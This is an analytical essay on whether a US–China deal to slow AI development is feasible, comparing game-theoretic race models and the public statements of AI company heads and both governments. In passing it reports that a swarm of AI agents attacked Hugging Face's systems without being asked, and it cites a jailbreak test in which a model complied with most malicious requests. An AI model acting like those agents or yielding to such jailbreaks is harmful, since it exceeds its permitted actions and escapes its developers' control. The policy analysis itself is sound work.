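The two papers differ over whose carelessness causes a disaster. In RAND's model, both countries suffer the full loss as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful country wins. A country whose rival is racing therefore can't reduce the danger by holding back.

In the moratorium paper, the risk of disaster depends only on how careful the winner is. In its first setting, a country that pauses while an equally capable rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no disaster. Joining the race would improve its chance of winning, but its victory would then carry a 15% chance of disaster. If disaster is bad enough, the country does better to pause.

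A small change to RAND's model shows that this assumption is enough to produce the disagreement. Suppose both countries lose c only when an accelerating country wins. If the slower country has a one in four chance of finishing first, holding back is better even against an accelerating rival once c is above 20. In the running example, this means haste must add about 22 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the slower country has only a one in ten chance, c must be above 80, which means haste must add about 89 points. If it has no chance, no value of c is high enough (own calculation).

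The right assumption therefore depends on the kind of deal. RAND's conclusion applies to a moratorium, because a country that has stopped all work can't win while its rival races. The moratorium paper's assumption actually suits a pacing agreement better, because a country that keeps developing AI carefully might still win. Unless its chance of finishing first is substantial, though, that country will want strong assurance that the other side is complying.

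### When each side can react

The conditions above assume that each side makes a single choice or keeps one pace throughout. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that can punish cheating in later rounds. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. They designed the model for profit-maximising companies but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

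In this model, safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, which is slower than full-speed development. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Once its capability exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β.

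The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level. Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which the firms respond only to the current state of the race:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
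| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the danger is smaller than this, both firms earn more from a race, so they are in a deadlock. In the middle range, the game is a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 for each unit of its current profit flow, slightly less than the 0.345 it would earn by racing immediately.

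This table contains no prisoner's dilemma. Each firm sees the other speed up and can respond at once, so pacing is an equilibrium whenever both firms prefer it to racing. The classic reason for expecting a deal to fail therefore depends on a delay between cheating and the response.

Fudenberg and Koh then add such a delay. A firm's progress stays hidden until it releases its model, so a firm that breaks the deal can build a lead before its rival finds out. With α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3, and safety that advances at half of full speed, the hazard cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one unit of time, a firm at full speed can multiply its profits by about seven if its rival stands still. Pacing survives a delay of up to about 0.6 units if the constant hazard is 0.9, but only about 0.09 units if it is 0.6. At a hazard of 1 or above, pacing survives any delay (own calculation from the paper's formula).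 Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is moderate. With any delay, joint racing also remains a possible equilibrium, however high the danger.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information about rivals increases the danger. The teams in that model choose only once, so they can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can also use it to detect cheating. Transparency is likely to help if the two governments can respond to what they see, and could do harm if they learn only that the race is close.

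Some of the model's assumptions make it too pessimistic about governments. It counts a disaster only as lost profits, but a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would pace at lower levels of danger. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would also fall, from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

Other assumptions are too optimistic. In the model, safety knowledge grows at the same rate whether or not the firms pause, but some safety research may require more advanced AI systems to study. Both firms also have the same top speed, so a follower always catches up with a leader that waits. Equal top speeds are hard to assume when the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China.

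### What happens when people play the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among different kinds of AI, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides the outcome of the teams' moves.

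The study's summary describes how often cooperation arose but gives no numbers. International agreements were a recurring theme, but cooperation was hard and "usually only achieved through top down intervention", such as a government nationalising its companies or forming a partnership with them. Even when teams agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required coordination. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, which casts some doubt on the assumption in most of the formal models that the race has a single winner. When one side fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI, much as Katzke and Futerman feared.

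This is weak evidence about what governments would do. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and are among the paper's four authors. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and their impressions aren't independent because they regularly compared notes. Most sessions included people who worked in AI or were training to, and all five conference sessions took place at events of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

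Another problem is that the designers decided when a team wins and when everyone loses, so the players' behavior can't show whether the real governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The sessions can still reveal difficulties that a two-player grid leaves out. For example, governments have to bring their own companies into line, and this difficulty came up even among players who understood the risks.

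| Model or study | Decisive assumption | Verdict on a deal |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice* | Disaster is no worse than the worst defeat | Weakens the case |
| Han and colleagues | Developers copy whoever is succeeding | Weakens it if the prize is near, supports it if the prize is distant |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | A race also brings a risk of war | Supports it |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Cooperation has benefits of its own | Supports it, but with assigned numbers |
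| Abraham and colleagues | Haste by either side endangers both, whoever wins | Supports it if the added danger outweighs the gain from speed, but each side needs assurance |
| Roussel and colleagues | Only the winner's level of care matters | Supports it, sometimes even without assurance |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Each side sees the other's progress and can respond | Supports it at moderate or high danger, less so if progress is hidden |
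| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Players behave as real decision-makers would | Weakens it slightly, because agreements were hard to reach and to trust |

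## What the heads of the AI companies have said, and what it implies

Each of these models requires two inputs, which are how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI and how bad that would be compared with the value of winning. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Ikaxas takes the first from the heads of the Western AI companies and assumes the second. To conclude that a deal with China is feasible "by their own lights", we also need to know whether the company heads want a slowdown and whether they believe China would keep to one, because neither follows from thinking AI is dangerous.

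### The danger

According to Ikaxas, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI have each given figures of 10% or more for the probability of doom. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have criticised putting a number on it. Altman has said only that the chance is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. Ikaxas gives no figure for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

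Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a one-sentence statement issued in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. It called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign. The statement is good evidence that three of the five were willing to call the danger serious in public, but it gave no probability of extinction and did not call for AI development to slow down. A signatory could consistently believe that the best way to reduce the risk was to build AI first and carefully.

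Some of their employees are blunter. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). He was backing up Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok 2026), Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. If Coxon is right, the leaders' public estimates are lower than what they believe. But this is one former employee's account of conversations that outsiders can't check.

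### Slowing down

At the end of July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking for the ability to "pace the frontier". According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, the signatories included Amodei and his fellow Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI employees signed it too. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, in a three-sentence statement about the need for "tools to deliberately pace the frontier". It did not promise to slow down, and it named no speed, date or event that would trigger a slowdown.

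In an earlier report on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build the next generation of AI), Anthropic wrote that a slowdown or pause would need the agreement of "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes this passage and calls the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control.

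Amodei went further in September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

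He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study during the extra time. He thinks today's models are different, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This fits Bostrom's view that a delay does the most good once researchers can test the dangerous systems directly.

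Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. Zuckerberg was not among the early endorsers.

The endorsements are weaker evidence than they look. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, points out in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that none of the three men named a rate of progress, so agreeing did not commit them to anything specific. He also writes that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump to stop a proposed self-regulator for the industry, because they thought it would entrench the three leading laboratories. If so, Musk helped to block a body that might have supervised a slowdown a few weeks before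 he endorsed slowing down. He could want a slowdown and still object to that regulator, but we can learn little from an endorsement until somebody proposes terms.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the same complaint about the whole debate. Nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so supporting it is much easier than defending any particular way of doing it.

### Amodei's path from a bigger lead to a slower race

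Amodei's views on China are the most useful here, because he has set them out at length and they have changed in some ways but not in others.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei discussed with ChinaTalk whether a race between the two countries was inevitable and how the United States should update its export controls, the rules that limit China's access to advanced chips. In a later essay about AI's risks, he warned of a global dictatorship that could see everything its subjects did. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls his reasoning strange, because he concedes that the people most likely to suffer from the Chinese Communist Party's AI-enabled repression are the Chinese themselves. In the model, repression inside China is a poor reason for Americans to assign a very large L to a Chinese victory. Military defeat would be a better reason, and Amodei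 also relies on it.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, described two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In the other, it does neither, and China catches up. Anthropic argued that prompt action might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thought they would go best when the United States had a large advantage.

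Anthropic gave safety as one reason for wanting an American lead. It argued that if Chinese companies were close behind, American companies would feel more pressure to release products without proper testing, and governments would be afraid to regulate. This argument agrees with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a close race makes teams cut corners. It also means that Anthropic was treating a lead as a substitute for an agreement, since a country far enough ahead can slow down on its own.

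Anthropic added that the word "race" can mislead, because there may be no point at which one side has conclusively won. Ikaxas instead assumes that whoever builds the first superintelligence wins for good. If Anthropic is right, winning is worth less than the model assumes, and a deal becomes feasible even when the risk of losing control is lower.

In June Amodei wrote in another essay that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind the risks to cybersecurity and biology. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that he still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls to shut autocracies out.

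*We Must Pace the Frontier* put coordination with China into the plan itself. Its three steps are:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
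3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and restated the third step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

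Amodei now wants to slow down, which he hadn't proposed in May, but he still wants to stay ahead. In the September essay he wrote that any slowdown among the democracies should be "limited by the lead" over Chinese projects. Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks that passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei argued that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them.

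The American lead is probably too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown that lasted only as long as the lead would fall short unless the lead were a full twelve months and one extra year were enough. The remaining time has to come from a longer lead or from Chinese participation. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead would be roughly enough, which may help explain why Amodei asks for tighter chip controls and a slowdown in the same essay. Sinha sees a tension between the two requests. They are compatible if the leader uses its lead to work on safety, but a rival cannot know that it will.

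### What he thinks China would agree to

Sinha reports that the essay's section on global coordination has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei modeled this on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. He conceded that companies might find ways around limits on the resources that go into AI.

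In interviews he was confident only about the lowest level. He told CBS News, Shultz reports, that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism, since "even the Chinese don't want that". In another interview, quoted in A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), he hoped that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping could agree on such a ban when they met later that month. He saw cooperation on a speed limit as a longer-term aim that would be "very difficult" because AI progress has military value. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that he also told CBS the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

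A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons is a much easier case than the AI race. Neither government gains much by helping terrorists make a plague, so T is low for both, and a country can comply with the ban without falling behind in the race. A successful ban would show that the two governments can negotiate, but not that they would keep an agreement that required them to give up an advantage.

Amodei's doubts about a speed limit could fit either of two games. If he means that the Chinese government would race even if it were sure the Americans were keeping to the limit, he is describing a prisoner's dilemma, at least for China. If he means that neither government would trust the other to keep to the limit, the game could still be a stag hunt. Military incentives suggest the first reading and his worries about checking compliance suggest the second, though he may well mean both.

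Amodei's argument against slowing down alone doesn't settle whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because holding back alone is bad in both. In the passage, which Bauschard (2026) quotes in full in *The Race to What?*, Amodei writes that Chinese projects will run the risks of losing control that American companies are preventing, and that if they avoid disaster they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. These outcomes make up S, the payoff for holding back while the other side races: a chance of disaster (qD) and, failing that, defeat (L). Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting, when he turns to China, that AI might escape its owners. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei mentions both outcomes in the passage. But he doesn't address there what either country would do if the other really stopped.

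Bauschard's other objection is stronger. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained people. Without an answer, it's hard to know how large W and L should be.

The passage also contains the assumption that American companies are careful and Chinese ones are not, which could make a deal fail. If an American project has an 8% chance of losing control and a Chinese one 20%, with the other values as before, racing alone is worth −10 to China and 2 to the United States (own calculation). China would keep a moratorium if the United States did, but the United States would break it. Both would end up racing, with payoffs of −12 and −13.2, when each could have had 0. Even if each government fears that the other is careless, a moratorium is not stable if each thinks its own AI is safe.

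Some evidence for such a difference comes from *2028*, in which Anthropic pointed out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cited a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These gaps are large, but they concern publication and misuse, and a model that refuses to help a criminal may still escape its developer's control. An American company's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. Shultz rejects the claim that American companies are carefully preventing such failures, and Amodei's account of the summer supports him on this point.

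### Putting the figures into the model

At a 10% chance of losing control, the game is a stag hunt only if losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. None of the five leaders is known to have stated such a ratio. Ikaxas supplied the ratio, so the conclusion combines the leaders' estimates of the risk with Ikaxas's view of the stakes.

The table shows how large D must be compared with W for each side to keep an agreement if the other side keeps it. For pacing, it assumes, as before, that a side that cheats is certain to win (own calculation).

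| Chance of losing control at full speed | Moratorium | Pacing that removes three-quarters of the risk | Pacing that removes half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 132 | 198 |
| 5% | 19 | 25 | 38 |
| 10% | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| 25% | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Altman's "not zero" could belong in any of these rows, or above them all. Someone who thinks human extinction is hundreds of times worse than winning is good would accept a deal even in the top row. Plenty of people think that, but Altman's phrase doesn't show that he does.

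The pacing columns matter more because the leaders endorsed pacing. At 10% risk and a ratio of nine, even a slowdown that removed the whole danger would only break even. Amodei's belief that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk is therefore as important as his estimate of its size. If he means cutting a 10% risk by three-quarters, the slowdown is worthwhile only at a ratio above 12, or above 18 if he means cutting it by half.

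A leader's published probability is also not the same thing as q. People who give a chance of "doom" often include misuse, war and other causes, whereas q covers only a builder's failure to control its own AI. Suppose that half of a 10% estimate comes from dangers that would exist whether or not this country raced. The part that counts is then 5%, and the required ratio for a moratorium rises from 9 to 19. (Misuse or war that the race itself brings about does count, since it makes racing less attractive.)

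Other adjustments lower the required ratio. A ten-year forecast includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. If a leader puts the chance of this at 50%, a 10% chance of losing control overall means a 20% chance once somebody builds it, and the required ratio falls to 4. Hubinger's figure also covers only outcomes in which everyone dies, so the chance of losing control in a less deadly way must be added to it.

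Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. In *Part 2* he rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. This is a problem for Ikaxas's argument. If careful work makes the risk very small for a country that builds unopposed, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, even if the present race is alarming.

He gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first would no longer apply if China stopped too. The expected benefits lower R, the payoff when both sides stop, and confidence in safe development lowers q. Together they could produce a deadlock. In the running example, a side that values a permanent joint stop at −5 and puts the risk at 5% would value a race at −4.5, so it would slightly prefer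 to race (own calculation). A pause of a few years would sacrifice much less than a permanent one, so this result doesn't rule out every moratorium.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. An answer to that question would help most. Amodei would have to compare R with the other payoffs, leaving aside the fear of China. thezvi presumes that he would still say no. If so, Amodei's own beliefs support a pacing deal at most, whereas Ikaxas's conclusion concerns an agreement not to build superintelligence.

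The payoffs that count are those of the governments. A company head may know more than a minister about the chance of losing control, but he has his own reasons for wanting to win, including his company's value and perhaps a longer life. His estimate of q is therefore useful evidence for both governments, but his ratio of D to W, if he ever stated one, would be much less useful.

### Talk that costs nothing, and steps that cost something

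Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Cheap talk can help people who want the same outcome, such as two friends agreeing where to meet. It works badly in this race, even when the race is a stag hunt. At a 20% risk, a side that intends to race gets −10 if the other holds back and −18 if the other races too. It therefore wants its rival to expect it to hold back, so a sincere side and an insincere one have the same reason to promise restraint. A costly signal is more informative because someone without the stated belief would be unlikely to send it.

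Company heads may even benefit financially from talking about danger. Anthropic filed a draft for a public share offering in early June, according to The Decoder, and Sinha writes that observers expect its value to exceed two trillion dollars. A product that seems powerful enough to threaten humanity could impress investors. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the offering, while others thought pacing was nowhere near enough. But investors might also prefer not to hear that the company's next product could kill them, and Coxon thinks executives tone down their fears for such audiences.

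Some also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for companies with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, doesn't address aligning the officials who would control it.

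Some facts count against the charge of regulatory capture. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected companies that obeyed it from lawsuits. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei opposes both provisions. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied with the law. Sinha adds that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which a captured government would be unlikely to do.

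Lobbying for export controls, by contrast, is weak evidence of concern about safety. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so the controls cost it little, and they hold back its Chinese competitors. According to thezvi, Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls. Shultz argues that distillation is a commercial problem that Amodei presents as a threat to national security. A person who sincerely feared Chinese AI would also want the controls, so the lobbying isn't evidence against Amodei's sincerity either. The lobbying may also make a deal harder to reach. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, cites research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to working with it against a common threat. The study didn't cover the leaders who would negotiate.

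The steps Anthropic has taken since September carry more weight. By the end of November it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No particular incident prompted the delay, and he said Anthropic would extend it if the work on security and alignment was not good enough by January. Anthropic slowed down while its competitor Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

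The six-week delay had a commercial cost, which makes it hard to claim that Amodei is only talking. But the delay was partly to protect the new model from theft, which is in any company's interest. Six weeks is also about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China, so a company could accept that delay even if it would refuse to slow down with China closer behind. The delay is therefore better evidence that Amodei takes the danger seriously than that he would accept a deal with China.

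Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from doing research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. Anthropic's own wait may be shorter because the company values restraint more when its competitors are bound too, or because it finds long waits easier to recommend than to accept. Only a law would show which explanation is right.

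The evaluator arrangement has turned out to be a weaker signal than the original promise. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. But in December thezvi wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators full employee-like access, because they had trade secrets to protect and found the arrangement expensive and annoying. Sinha compares the evaluators with bank examiners, whom Amodei had cited as a precedent. A bank examiner works for the government, whereas the AI company invites the evaluator, signs the contract and keeps a narrow power to remove material from the reports. One likely evaluator is METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sinha reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has complained that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. The evaluators' access would not reassure a foreign government,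 because a company can narrow it when it becomes inconvenient.

Sacks objects more simply that the two leading companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down. Grace (2026) had raised a similar point in April in *An easy coordination problem?*, asking why four people as powerful as Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei can't settle the matter among themselves when they all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity.

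Part of the answer is legal, since Amodei thinks that some agreements between the companies need government support. Another part follows from the model, in which a company that slows down alone gives up its place and removes little of the danger, because the others carry on. A leader who keeps racing is therefore not necessarily lying about the risk, and Google's releases don't show that Hassabis was insincere. Still, four companies that agreed could remove much more of the danger than one. If their heads can't reach even a limited agreement when all of them answer to laws in democratic countries, their failure gives the two governments little reason to think that a wider one would be easy.

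### The Chinese companies

Ikaxas's argument covers only Western leaders, although a deal needs two willing sides. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded in the week after Amodei's essay, discussed whether China would slow down too, and described the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank". Anthropic's *2028* says that executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry that a lack of chips will leave them further behind. One executive called the effect of getting more American chips "huge, really huge".

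These remarks show that the Chinese companies want to go faster than they can. We can't tell from them whether the same people would welcome a slowdown that also bound the Americans, and a company that is behind has an obvious interest in a slowdown that would let it catch up. Anthropic also reported that a growing number of researchers in Chinese laboratories are concerned about safety, though it saw little effect on what the laboratories do.

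Smith thinks that advocates of AI safety have neglected this side of the problem and need to make China "properly scared". The model shows why that might be necessary. Suppose that American leaders put the chance of losing control of AI at 20% and the Chinese government puts it at 5%. By China's own estimate, racing while America pauses is then worth 5, so China would break a moratorium even if the Americans kept it, and an American government that knew this would not pause in the first place.

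## Whether the two governments see the same payoffs

Neither government has published an estimate of q or said how it would weigh losing control against winning, so we have to infer both from speeches and policy. In many official statements, officials assume that the other side is racing, so the statements give little evidence of whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. That depends on what a government would do if its rival really stopped (T against R).

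### The American government

*MAD problem* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told the Wall Street Journal in April 2026 that "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over". In September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". In the model, both statements amount to a very high value of L. But q* doesn't depend on L, so someone could agree with him and still want both countries to stop.

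His argument against slowing down leaves the same question open. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change this calculation. A week later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). Johnson, too, was talking about a pause that China would not join.

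Bessent has also said that America's biggest risk on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If the chance of winning is even and the other values are those in the running example, defeat is a bigger danger than losing control only when q is below about 5%, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. But someone who put q at 20% could also consider defeat the bigger danger if he set L above 45, making defeat at least half as bad as losing control. He would then be in a stag hunt (own calculation).

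President Trump's statements point more clearly towards racing. In mid-September he played down calls for a slowdown, saying that America was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). That slogan leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of the AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" and opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Someone who believes this has a high W and a low q, and would probably race even if China stopped.

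The next day Trump told reporters the technology "may be too super" and that he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that Trump gave no details. The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to global rules but not to an arrangement between two leaders, or if the guardrails won't slow anything down. He seems to take the danger more seriously than he did in September, but he hasn't said he would accept a slower race.

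The administration's policy has been more cautious than its rhetoric. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system for the most advanced models. Officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Because these measures held back American companies and exempted Chinese open models, they are better evidence of official concern than a speech. However, they restrict only the release of models, so a company can keep building the next one.

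The White House accord is weaker evidence. The Associated Press reported at the end of September that Trump had signed it with leading AI companies, which would police themselves. Because the accord is voluntary, the government gave up little by signing it, and a foreign government has little reason to rely on it.

Bessent sounded more cooperative in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and spoke of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Ten days later he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, as the newspaper's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Like Anthropic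 in *2028*, he treats being ahead as a form of safety. A government that thinks this way will see a joint slowdown as dangerous if it might shrink the lead.

### The Chinese government

Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, he asked countries to ensure "that AI is always under human control". He used similar language at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He did so again when the two met in Shenzhen in November, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites Chinese state media. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

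Such remarks are hard to turn into a value for q. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing, where the term generally means the opposite of whatever the writer means by control. Xi may be thinking of an AI that escapes its developer, or of one that does things the Communist Party doesn't want.

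When reporters asked about Amodei's slowdown proposal on 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) also quotes him calling for open and inclusive development. Guo didn't say whether China would slow down if the United States did. Amodei had paired his proposal with a demand for tighter chip controls on China, so the reply doesn't show how Beijing would answer an offer that bound both sides equally.

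The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". But its editorial also accepted that the danger was real. According to The Straits Times, it warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

Chinese commentators quoted in the same newspaper doubt that Americans would keep an agreement. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, as saying that no company will really slow down and that all of them "want others to slow down while they keep running". In the model's terms, Ma thinks T is greater than R for the American companies. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thinks talk of runaway AI gives companies a face-saving excuse, because their huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Anthropic's later decision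 to delay a training run is evidence against Ma's claim, though Google's series of releases during the same weeks supports it.

This suspicion is older than the slowdown debate. In 2024 American officials and technical experts met a Chinese delegation in Geneva for talks on AI risk. The Chinese side dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have left Chinese officials wary of deals with a stronger partner that might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status.

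A trap of this kind could work in two ways, with different remedies. If the Americans secretly carried on, China would end up with S, and inspections would help. If the Americans kept their promise but the terms made China permanently second, R itself would be bad for China, and only better terms would help.

Some Americans are just as suspicious of Chinese proposals. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks China's stated concern about AI safety is performative and meant to make Americans look bad. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) sees the World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to build a rival to the British and American institutes that test frontier models.

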